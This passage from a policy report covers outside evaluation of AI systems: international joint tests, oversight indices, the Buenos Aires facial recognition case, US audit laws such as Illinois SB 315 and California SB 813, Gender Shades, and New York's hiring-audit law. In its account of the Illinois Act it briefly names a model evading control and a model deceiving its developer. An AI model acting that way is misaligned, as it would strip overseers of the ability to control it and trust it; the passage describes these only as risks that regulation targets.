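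The EU's AI Office had almost the opposite role. It was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), but Adan and colleagues found no record of it designing new parts of the exercise.

There is a reasonable case for dividing the work this way, because Singapore had a testing platform, Kenya had Kiswahili speakers, and building ten platforms would have wasted money. "Extractive" is a harsh word for an exercise that credited Kenyan staff as co-authors and used their tasks. Kenya and Canada may even have chosen their roles, though the documents cannot show whether they did.

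But the scoring in the third exercise suggests that this division of authority has a drawback. AI models judged the agents' behaviour, and the people who checked the judgements disagreed with 15% to 41% of them, depending on which model did the judging. In most risk categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to spot errors in the Kiswahili judgements, but they had little control over the scoring system. India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, has no institute in the network. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the division of authority caused the errors.

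Control also affects who can follow up a result. The third exercise suggested that agents could mishandle sensitive information during ordinary work, even without an attack. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes then ran their own test of 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee, and reported it in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing resources of its own for a similar study of fraud.

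Kenya may be closer to independence on some tests than this suggests. Vij and colleagues put the data and measures from the second exercise into Moonshot, Singapore's open-source testing platform. With enough computing power, Kenya could use Moonshot to repeat that test on its own computers.

The study relies on public documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's and may leave out some roles entirely. The 12 projects were those visible enough to find and documented well enough to code, so they cannot show how common each arrangement is across Africa. Kenya's work in two of the joint tests makes up two of the 12 projects, so the African and international results partly overlap. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, which could show whether Kenya asked to run models.

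### Oversight in 135 countries

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) is a much wider survey, covering 135 countries and territories from November 2023 to September 2025. Local researchers answered up to 382 questions about government rules, their implementation and civil society activity, and a separate team reviewed the evidence. Government policy makes up 60% of a country's score, general conditions such as the rule of law 30%, and civil society 10%. Countries lose points if there is credible evidence that their government used AI in unacceptable ways, such as mass facial recognition.

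Adams and colleagues gave developed countries an average score of 55 out of 100 and developing countries 27. Where rules or policies existed, they found evidence of implementation in 66% of cases in developed countries and 45% in developing ones. They give two figures for the number of countries with independent oversight bodies, only 28 or 29, and two for the number with a working way for civil society groups to take part in AI governance, 36 or 40.

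A country with weak public institutions can still have an active civil society. South Africa ranked 77th overall and scored only 11 for government policy, but it scored 44 for civil society, slightly above Norway, which ranked first. Some countries may therefore have active watchdogs but few public bodies that can use their findings.

The index cannot show whether those watchdogs could test an AI system. Its civil society score depends largely on the number and range of initiatives, so both a public awareness campaign and an investigation can count. Adams and colleagues also stopped tracking universities in this edition, to reduce the work for local researchers. A country with good investigators may lose points because they exposed government misuse that would have stayed hidden elsewhere.

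### A court-ordered audit in Buenos Aires

Argentina shows how far local groups can get without a testing platform. In 2019 Buenos Aires added facial recognition software to some of its street cameras. The software compared passers-by with a national database of fugitives and alerted police to matches, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires’ Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional*. Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’s facial recognition system to be examined by court* cites a Wired investigation that linked 140 database errors to arbitrary police checks or arrests. The article also reports that security agencies had irregularly accessed biometric data on seven million people, including the president.

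Local rights groups, including CELS, challenged the system in court, and a judge ruled against the city in September 2022. According to CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires* (2023), an appeal court upheld the decision and barred the city from restarting the system until it met conditions including an audit, a privacy assessment and a way to supervise the system.

Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo* reports that a court told the city and three groups, CELS, ODIA and Vía Libre, to work out an institutional framework and a budget for auditing the system. By February 2024 the two sides still had not agreed how to audit it. The order gave the groups some control over the audit's design, but the city kept the software and the records.

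In August 2026 the city legislature had still not set up the commission that was supposed to oversee the system, and the ombudsman's office had never filed its required reports, according to JURIST's *Amnesty International decries Argentina’s expanding AI surveillance as tool of social control*. Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) found that the city had meanwhile installed more cameras and the national security ministry had bought a licence for Clearview AI's facial recognition. The rights groups had stopped one system, but the country still had no permanent body to examine new ones.

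Courts can also help outsiders get technical evidence. Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled that the authorities violated the right to public information by refusing to disclose the source code of a public health app, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. A binding 2025 directive also requires Colombian public bodies to disclose the purpose, data and developer of their algorithms. Outsiders can use these rights without expensive computers, but someone still needs the skills to examine the code.

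### Computing credits or local computers

Many companies offer researchers free computing credits. Researchers in countries with few resources probably need them more than those at universities in rich countries. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power. Credits can quickly make a single study possible. AfroBench, for example, used them to cover 64 languages.

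Credits are much less useful for repeating a study. IrokoBench, a test in 17 African languages, relied on five short-term sources of support. None of the programmes that Adan and colleagues examined renews automatically, and none of the commercial ones discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. A team that uses credits from the company it is testing must also consider whether a critical result might affect its next application.

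Locally controlled computers would do more to help teams keep testing over time. A team could test each new open-weight model, or repeat a check when a ministry updated its software, without applying for computing credits every time. It could also keep health or welfare records inside the country. The cost need not be huge, since Sunbird used 20 hours of computing and Barcelona used a single graphics card.

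A data centre in Nairobi could not run a commercial model if the developer refused to release the weights, so local evaluators would still need the developer's permission to use it. Owning computers would also not give Kenya a say in how a joint test defined harm. If the government owned the computers, it could refuse computing time to researchers investigating its own systems.

Changing the rules of joint tests might cost least. Adan and colleagues want each participant to have direct access to models and to lead the work on at least one type of harm, including the scoring. Under those rules, Kenya could have designed the whole fraud section instead of ten tasks within it. Institutes with little money can also save by testing in stages. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from the institute's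 French counterpart to first identify the decision a test should inform, then use a quick, light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

### Sharing one facility

Countries could also share computers. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing centres that explicitly serve developing countries, with money from development banks and priority for work in the public interest. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the United States and its allies should pool money for expensive infrastructure, but for building advanced AI rather than evaluating it.

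Sharing chips could be cheaper because evaluators may need many of them for only part of the year. Suppose five countries each need 64 chips for ten weeks a year. By taking turns, they could share 64 chips that would be in use for 50 weeks, instead of buying 320 that would sit idle for 42. They could also share engineers. The saving would shrink if all five wanted to test a new model in the week of its release, which seems likely.

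A shared centre could still leave member countries without control over evaluation if its host decided who could use it and for what. To prevent this, the members could sign an agreement that guaranteed each country a fixed number of hours of use for several years and let it choose its own tests and publish the results. Some countries would still need a few computers at home for records that could not lawfully be sent abroad.

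A worldwide agreement may take a long time. ICAAD reports that the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, drew participants from nearly 170 countries but ended without a negotiated document. A few neighbouring countries could start with a regional centre instead.

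## What do new laws give outside evaluators to do?

An evaluator with money and computers can run tests but cannot oblige a company to take part. In 2026 American lawmakers began to create that obligation, and to decide who may call themselves an evaluator. Several of their measures use the term *independent verification organisation* (IVO) for an outside evaluator that a public authority has licensed or designated to judge whether an AI system meets set criteria.

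| Measure | Who is evaluated | Compulsory? | Who approves the evaluator | Which risks count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (law, September 2026) | Any company that wants an assessment | No | The state's Government Operations Agency | Any risk from an AI system or model |
| California AB 1405 (law, September 2026) | Any organisation that commissions an audit of its compliance with state law | Auditors must register from 2029, but nobody has to commission an audit | The same agency keeps the register | Whatever state law covers |
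| Connecticut HB 5222 (law, May 2026) | Companies that volunteer | No | The Department of Consumer Protection | Risks chosen by the state |
| Illinois SB 315 (law, July 2026) | Developers of the most advanced models with revenue above $500 million a year | Yes, every year from 2028 | Nobody; the developer hires an auditor who meets the legal conditions | Catastrophic |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (bill in Congress) | Developers above set levels of revenue and AI spending | Yes, if passed | The Department of Commerce, for evaluators of the largest developers | Catastrophic |
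| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Developers of the most advanced models with revenue above $500 million a year | Yes, if passed | CAISI, the federal AI testing centre | Catastrophic |

Three of these six measures require or would require companies to undergo audits, and all three deal only with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. The California and Connecticut laws could also cover a hiring tool or a benefit score, but only if a company asks for the assessment. Kalkar and colleagues, who compared these measures, also list a Virginia law that orders a study of IVOs and an Ohio bill that would create a voluntary licence.

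### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, but the first to make them hire an outside auditor, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Suppose a developer has trained such a model and earned $2 billion last year. From January 2028 it would have to do the following:

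1. The developer publishes a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.
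2. It hires an auditor with experience of employing or contracting specialists in the safety of these models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays, but the fee cannot depend on the result.
3. The auditor receives all the materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and can restrict note-taking.
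4. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules, explains any important departures and assesses its internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report.
5. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a copy of the report. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must explain what kind of material it removed and why.

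The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed its own framework, and the Act does not require any test of the model. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it. But the Act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor might catch a developer that described a dangerous model as safe.

State officials may see little more of a developer's audit report than the public does. Under Illinois SB 315, the developer sends the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency the redacted copy, and if they ask for access to the report, the developer can still make the permitted redactions. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, describes the duty more broadly, as giving them the audit report. Another clause of the Act exempts unredacted reports held by officials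 from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some of them. A court may have to decide what officials can demand.

The revenue threshold also leaves a gap. A start-up that spent $2 billion on a frontier model and earned only $40 million a year would have to publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, but would not need an audit.

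### Voluntary schemes in California and Connecticut

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and the procedures for suspending them, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must explain which benchmarks and methods they propose to use. A designated IVO may charge a market-rate fee to the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

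No company has to hire an IVO, and SB 813 does not require an IVO to publish what it finds. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, funding and governance. A reader of all these reports could learn how an IVO tests hiring tools without learning that a particular tool had failed.

The second law sets up a public register of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that, from January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out certain audits. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors cannot seek or accept a job with a client while taking part in its audit. An earlier version would have barred them from working for the client for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that rule.

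Journalists probably would not have to join the register. SB 813, the companion law, defines the relevant audits as checks done on behalf of somebody else, covering the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. If the register uses the same definition, a reporter who tests a hiring tool for her own newspaper would not have to sign up.

Connecticut's scheme is part of a broader consumer protection law. The state can approve up to five IVOs for a pilot, and a university policy institute will evaluate the results and make recommendations (Connecticut General Assembly (2026)). This evaluation could provide some of the first evidence on whether IVOs find problems that companies have missed.

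### Proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and went to committee in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). Under the bill, a "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years, and a "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026). Large developers would need an annual independent audit of whether they had followed their own safety framework. Licensed IVOs would also assess whether very large developers' frameworks adequately reduced catastrophic risks (BillTrack50). Kalkar and colleagues report that these assessments would happen every six months.

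The second duty goes further than the Illinois law, because an IVO could find that a developer had followed its framework perfectly but that the framework was inadequate.

The bill develops one part of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that two of the bill's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released in June (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Under the draft, CAISI would license the IVOs, and every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one (Cybersecurity Dive). The draft would also override some state laws on AI. Illinois has partly prepared for a federal law. Its Act lets developers comply by following federal rules that the state has recognised as at least equivalent to its own, including on independent audits.

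### The White House accord

Some companies have already promised to hire auditors. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

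The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. The White House announcement leaves the hiring to them, and Kalkar and colleagues describe the accord as an endorsement of self-regulation, in which developers choose and pay their own evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators and might be able to count one of them as their auditor. The accord applies sooner than the Illinois law, but it is voluntary, and a company that broke it would mainly risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure.

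### Outside experts in the European Union

In the EU, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. It can choose them from its Scientific Panel, whose formal warnings can prompt an evaluation, or from elsewhere. These experts act under the Commission's legal powers, so they do not need an invitation from the developer.

The arrangements for high-risk products are closer to the American ones. National authorities approve private certification bodies, which the AI Act calls *notified bodies*, to check some products before they go on sale. The manufacturer normally chooses and pays the body. These bodies examine many medical devices and some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. Makers of hiring tools and benefit-scoring systems generally assess their own products, even though the Act classes these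 uses as high-risk.

Anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they have not been harmed themselves. A tenants' union could complain about a housing score on behalf of people who were afraid to give their names. The authority must take the complaint into account when it plans its work, but the Act does not entitle the union to a decision or a test of the software. Equality bodies and similar institutions have the stronger right to request a test under Article 77.

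### The case for licensing private evaluators

Supporters of IVOs want an alternative to trusting developers' own tests. Senator Jerry McNerney, SB 813's author, and Fathom, a non-profit that sponsored the bill, present IVOs as experts who can check whether safeguards work as intended (ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*). Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2025 Fathom survey in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs, though Fathom was promoting them at the time.

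Private evaluators can also act quickly. Leading developers release new models about every two months, and few legislatures could rewrite their technical rules that often. An IVO could add a test as soon as a new danger appeared. The Ohio bill would also let the state withdraw a licence from an evaluator whose methods had become obsolete.

Expertise is another reason, since public agencies often cannot match private salaries. Raji and colleagues judged in 2022 that AI oversight needed far more scale, expertise and agility than government agencies had. An IVO that specialised in medicine could pay doctors and engineers to work together, and could test products for many hospitals.

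Supporters also hope that competition will improve the tests. If a state approved five IVOs, one might discover a fault that the others' methods missed, and the others would then have reason to copy its method. But evaluators may compete to be lenient. Raji and colleagues cite research on vehicle inspections in which drivers who could choose their inspector preferred one more likely to pass the car. Competition is more likely to raise standards if somebody other than the evaluated company chooses the evaluator, as in the proposals for a pooled fund.

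The California Chamber of Commerce objected that licensing had come too early. Its representative told legislators that AI auditing lacked objective standards, so a register would encourage "inconsistent or questionable audit quality". The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported AB 1405, compared registered AI auditors to the accountants who check companies' financial statements (Citizen Portal). The final timetable partly addresses the Chamber's objection, because the state must publish its criteria for IVOs a year before registration becomes compulsory. But those criteria apply only to IVOs, and most registered auditors may never seek that status.

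### What the compulsory audits leave out

Kalkar and colleagues mainly object that these laws concentrate on catastrophes and on the companies that build the largest models. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 20,000 qualified applicants. The Illinois audit would not cover the harm, because nobody dies and lost wages are not property damage from a single incident. If the firm that sells the tool built it on another company's model, the firm is not a frontier developer, so the audit would not cover the firm or the tool either.

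An audit of the underlying model would not fill the gap, because the model's risks depend on how it is used. The same model might draft emails in one office and rank job applicants in another. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want each finding to apply only to a named version of a system, used for a stated purpose in a particular setting. They cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Most of these organisations need to know whether a tool works for their own staff and customers, which they cannot learn from a report on whether the tool's developer has prepared for a biological attack.

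Kalkar and colleagues also worry that compulsory audits will shape the new profession. If the only guaranteed customers are a few frontier developers, evaluators will hire and train people to answer those developers' questions. They cite a draft bill that Anthropic suggested to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Center for Democracy and Technology also warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most. A law that covers everyday uses can still fail if it is too narrow, and the Center gives New York City's law on hiring audits as an example.

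One reply is that catastrophes need checks in advance more than other harms do. A rejected applicant can sue under existing discrimination law and win compensation, but no court could undo a mass killing. This justifies starting with catastrophic risks, but it is a weaker reason to leave everyday systems to voluntary checks, because applicants often don't know that software rejected them and so have little chance to sue.

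A stronger reply is that there are too few evaluators to examine every hiring tool and chatbot. Kalkar and colleagues agree that many systems don't need outside evaluation, and that a developer's own tests or existing industry rules are sometimes enough. They propose that lawmakers select systems based on how severe and reversible the possible harm is, how sensitive the data is, how many people the system affects, how vulnerable those people are, and how easily they can challenge a decision. A benefit-scoring system would probably qualify, while a tool that drafts emails would not. Vietnam's law already bases its requirements on how a system is used in a similar way. Cooley reports that the law requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes.

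### How a certificate could affect a lawsuit

A company may want an IVO's approval partly for use in court. In Connecticut, IVO-verified companies can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, according to Kalkar and colleagues. An early version of California's SB 813 would have offered a stronger benefit, giving developers of certified models a legal presumption in their favour when someone sued over harm (LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*). The final law provides only that the existence of an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

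Suppose a medical chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose of a drug, and she sues its developer for carelessness. The developer replies that an IVO assessed the chatbot last year. Under a presumption, the patient might have had to prove that the developer was careless despite the certificate, probably without having seen the evaluator's working papers. Under the final Californian law, the judge or jury can consider the audit but give it little weight if, for example, the IVO never tested questions about doses.

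Under the weaker benefit, SB 813 makes it relevant that a company had an audit done to a recognised standard, whatever the audit found. A developer could therefore mention the audit and leave out its criticisms, unless the patient's lawyers obtained the report.

Supporters can answer that a voluntary scheme has to offer companies something, or only the most careful will join. An injured patient could also be better off with an audit than without one, if they can obtain the report. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become evidence against them, particularly if the reports reveal risks that the company knew about and did not fix.

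Protecting evaluators from lawsuits is harder to defend. The Great American AI Act draft would make licensed independent verification organizations immune except for wilful misconduct, so someone harmed by an AI product could not sue an evaluator that was merely careless. Without any protection, small evaluators might be unable to buy insurance or might refuse to examine risky products. Raji and colleagues prefer a more limited protection, with professional standards defining when an auditor is liable. Auditors could lose their credentials for serious breaches, such as selling a client's information to a competitor.

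### How the laws compare with Raji and colleagues' design

Raji and colleagues based their proposed audit system on evidence from other industries. The system would begin with a national service for reporting harm from AI, modelled partly on the American database of drug side effects. Regulators would look for products that attracted repeated complaints, then pay outside auditors to examine them or offer rewards for finding faults. Reports to the American vaccine database have helped predict safety problems, which is some evidence that this approach works. The service would also have to seek out people who seldom complain.

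Illinois will let members of the public report only "critical" incidents, which are those involving deaths, injuries, a catastrophe or a model that deceives its developer in dangerous ways. A family's wrongful investigation for benefit fraud would not qualify. The reports also do not determine who is audited, because every large frontier developer must have an audit each year. The EU's complaint system is closer to the proposal, since it covers any breach of the AI Act and can point authorities towards a product.

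Raji and colleagues recommend that a professional organisation accredit auditors, instead of the state licensing them. Licences tend to reduce the number of people who can do a job, and the evidence that they improve the work is mixed. Changes to the licensing rules for American accountants had no meaningful effect on quality, and stricter rules for dentists did not improve their patients' average results. The evidence for training is better. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

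An oversight board would set standards for accredited auditors and discipline those who broke them. It could also make auditors change clients regularly and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. California's agency will have some of these powers. It can suspend IVOs and investigate registered auditors, but SB 813 does not require it to recheck a sample of finished audits, so it may depend on complaints to discover bad work. Illinois has no such board, and its developers choose auditors that no public body has approved.

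Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the most serious weakness in AI auditing. Illinois has done the most to fix it, by giving auditors a legal right to the materials they need. In California, an IVO has to negotiate for access with the company that is paying it. Even a legal right may not be enough if the company selects the evidence. Raji and colleagues describe a study of PwC's factory inspections, in which the accountancy firm missed major violations partly because managers had screened the records and interviews beforehand. Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company could not pass by withholding documents.

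Under Raji and colleagues' plan, public interest groups, law firms and journalists could also become accredited and gain access. California's definition of an AI auditor includes universities and non-profits, but neither its laws nor the Illinois Act gives them a right to examine a company that has not hired them. Those not hired would have to work from published results. Raji and colleagues want summaries of every audit in a single database, open to the public or to vetted users. In Illinois, readers will have to visit each developer's website to find its report, from which the developer may have removed material.

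## Does outside scrutiny change what companies and governments do?

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) found in *AI auditing* that only some audits led to consequences such as a redesigned product, a recall or a new rule, and described this kind of impact as "fairly uncommon". They collected 341 academic papers on AI audits from 2018 to 2022, and looked at audits by journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies.

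Part of the reason is that few auditors have both access and freedom. Birhane and colleagues also count taking the results to people who can use them as a stage of the audit, and a researcher who skips it may write a good paper without affecting the product. The sample of academic papers leaves out general science journals, so it misses some influential audits, such as the one of the American health algorithm.

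### Reputation, courts, regulators and buyers

Bad publicity can change what a company does within weeks and needs no new law. It works best when the investigator names the company, the result is easy to understand, and the company cares what its audience thinks. A supplier that sells only to police forces or landlords may not mind if the people it scores dislike it.

Courts can force an organisation to change even when bad publicity does not. A lawsuit needs a claimant with the right to sue, a law that the system may have broken, usable evidence and enough money for a long case. The Dutch campaigners against SyRI had all of these. The French case over benefit scoring began in 2024 and is still running.

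A regulator can act for people who cannot afford a lawyer, but only if it has a rule to enforce, the power to demand records, and staff who will use that power. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) gives the example of the British data protection authority, which fined TikTok for misusing children's data.

Buyers can refuse to pay for a bad system only if they see the findings before they sign a contract and can either use another supplier or manage without the product. A hospital choosing between two risk scores could ask both sellers for error rates by race and reject a seller that refused. Patients and job applicants can't choose which system is used on them.

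### Gender Shades and the companies it named

The strongest evidence that publicity can change a product comes from facial analysis. In 2017 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services that classified faces as male or female. Existing test collections contained mostly light-skinned men, so they built a new one from photographs of members of parliament, in which about 45% of the faces were women's and 46% had darker skin.

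In December 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent Microsoft, IBM and Megvii (the Chinese company behind Face++) a version of their paper that didn't name the companies. Two months later they published the results with the names, and The New York Times covered the study.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the percentage of faces each service misclassified.

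| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 | Not tested | 0.0 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 | Not tested | 0.0 |

All three companies named in Gender Shades released new versions of their services within seven months. IBM took 66 days, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the paper when they announced their updates. The services improved for darker-skinned women without getting worse for everyone else. Microsoft's overall error rate, for example, fell from 6.2% to about 0.5%.

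Raji and Buolamwini think naming several competitors at once helped, because a company that did nothing would have looked worse than a rival that fixed its product. The audit did not cover Amazon, whose error rate for darker-skinned women in 2018 was close to what IBM's and Face++'s had been before the audit, which fits this explanation.

### Why the result may not generalise

Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the follow-up cannot show how fast they were improving without being named. Two companies are a small comparison group, and the researchers did not choose them at random. They picked Kairos partly because it had publicly responded to Gender Shades, so the first audit had already affected it. Buolamwini worked on both studies, though error rates are harder to interpret favourably than a company's attitude.

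The services improved on the task the audit measured. A year later, federal tests of a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person, still found much higher error rates for Asian and African American faces. The services might also have done less well on a new set of photographs.

A system's measured error rate can depend heavily on which answers the tester counts. Using a similar test, IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the follow-up found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its system was at least 99% confident. Leaving out uncertain answers makes a system look more accurate than it will be for a customer who uses every answer.

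Some attempts to fix the bias caused new problems. IBM built a more varied collection of faces from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose users had not agreed to have their photos used for facial recognition.

Gender Shades was also unusually easy to repeat, because anyone could pay to use the services and the results fitted in a small table. Customers could switch to a competitor. A welfare fraud score has none of these features. Outsiders may need years to get the records, and claimants cannot go to another welfare agency.

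The audit's influence extended beyond the products it tested. Campaigners and members of Congress cited it when they questioned police use of facial recognition. In June 2020 IBM left the market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling the technology to police, at least for a time. But these decisions came during nationwide protests over racism and policing, so the audit was probably only one of several causes.

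### What New York's hiring law requires

New York City tried to create similar pressure through legislation. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. Every year, they must hire an independent auditor to compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity. They must also post a summary on their website and tell candidates about the tool. The penalty can be $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

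The auditor calculates impact ratios, but the law sets no minimum. A tool that selected women at half the rate of men would comply if the employer published the figure. The law relies on applicants avoiding employers with bad results and on employers fearing a discrimination case under other laws. Under the four-fifths rule, federal enforcers have traditionally treated an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

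*Null Compliance* (2024) tested how much of this information reached applicants. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers for corrections, which brought the totals to 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

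Most of the employers came from a list of those that had hired Cornell graduates, so the study provides little evidence about warehouses or fast-food restaurants. It also could not include notices that employers sent only after someone had applied.

### Why silence is impossible to interpret

The study cannot show that the other 373 employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, such as a recruiter's. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways.

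Suppose two shops use the same software to score applicants. The first bases 60% of its decision on the score and 40% on an interview, while the second weights the two equally. As a result, only the first needs an audit. Applicants see the same online form at both shops and can't find out the weights.

When outsiders can't find an employer's audit, the employer may use no tool, have decided that its tool is exempt, have never heard of the law, or be waiting for an auditor. It may also have hidden the report deep in its website, or have received a bad result and kept it private. *Null Compliance* uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether a missing report breaks the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

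The compliance rate can't be calculated because it is not known how many of the 391 employers the law covered. Assuming it covered all 18 that published audits, the rate would be 90% if it covered 20 employers in total and 9% if it covered 200.

Employers also have a financial reason to stay silent. A year-long violation would cost at most $547,500, while publishing a ratio below 0.8 could help applicants win a lawsuit that costs the employer much more. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The researchers also learned of an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports they found were below that level, but employers with worse results may have been less likely to publish them.

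The city could remove much of this uncertainty by requiring every large employer to file a short statement each year, whether or not it thinks the law applies. An employer would either declare that it used no such tool, or name the tool and explain why it was exempt. Some employers might lie, but failing to file would be a clear violation.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's consumer protection agency mostly waited for complaints, but people who tried to complain may not have reached it. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer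 that had supposedly broken the law.

The agency had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the 32 names came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Outsiders had therefore done much of the work of finding companies to check, for both the city and the state. However, the lists covered only companies that had published something, so the review could not identify companies that should have published but hadn't.

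The agency accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to handle complaints properly, use the city's technical experts and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools. Citing limited resources, it refused to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, report that the agency saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak evidence that companies comply, because the agency had hardly looked for violations and the law makes them hard to find.

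The comptroller has also examined the city's use of AI. In 2023 his auditors found that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework", according to City & State (2023). A 2026 report discussed the city's reliance on its agencies to report their own tools. The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools (City & State, 2026). A longer list is useful, but it does not show how many tools are missing from it.

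### How an audit can mislead

A published audit can do harm if readers trust it more than they should. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting reports published under the New York law up to November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Two of the researchers work for the ACLU, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

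In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. So employers do publish some unflattering results, though one low ratio can be easy to overlook among the many in an audit. Missing data was the larger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor left some applicants out of the calculation because their sex or race was unknown.

A hypothetical tool selects half of all male applicants and 40 of the 100 applicants known to be women. The impact ratio for women is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths rule. The sex of another 100 applicants is unknown. If all 100 were women, the ratio would fall to 0.4 if the tool had rejected them all (40 of 200 women selected) and rise to 1.4 if it had selected them all (140 of 200).

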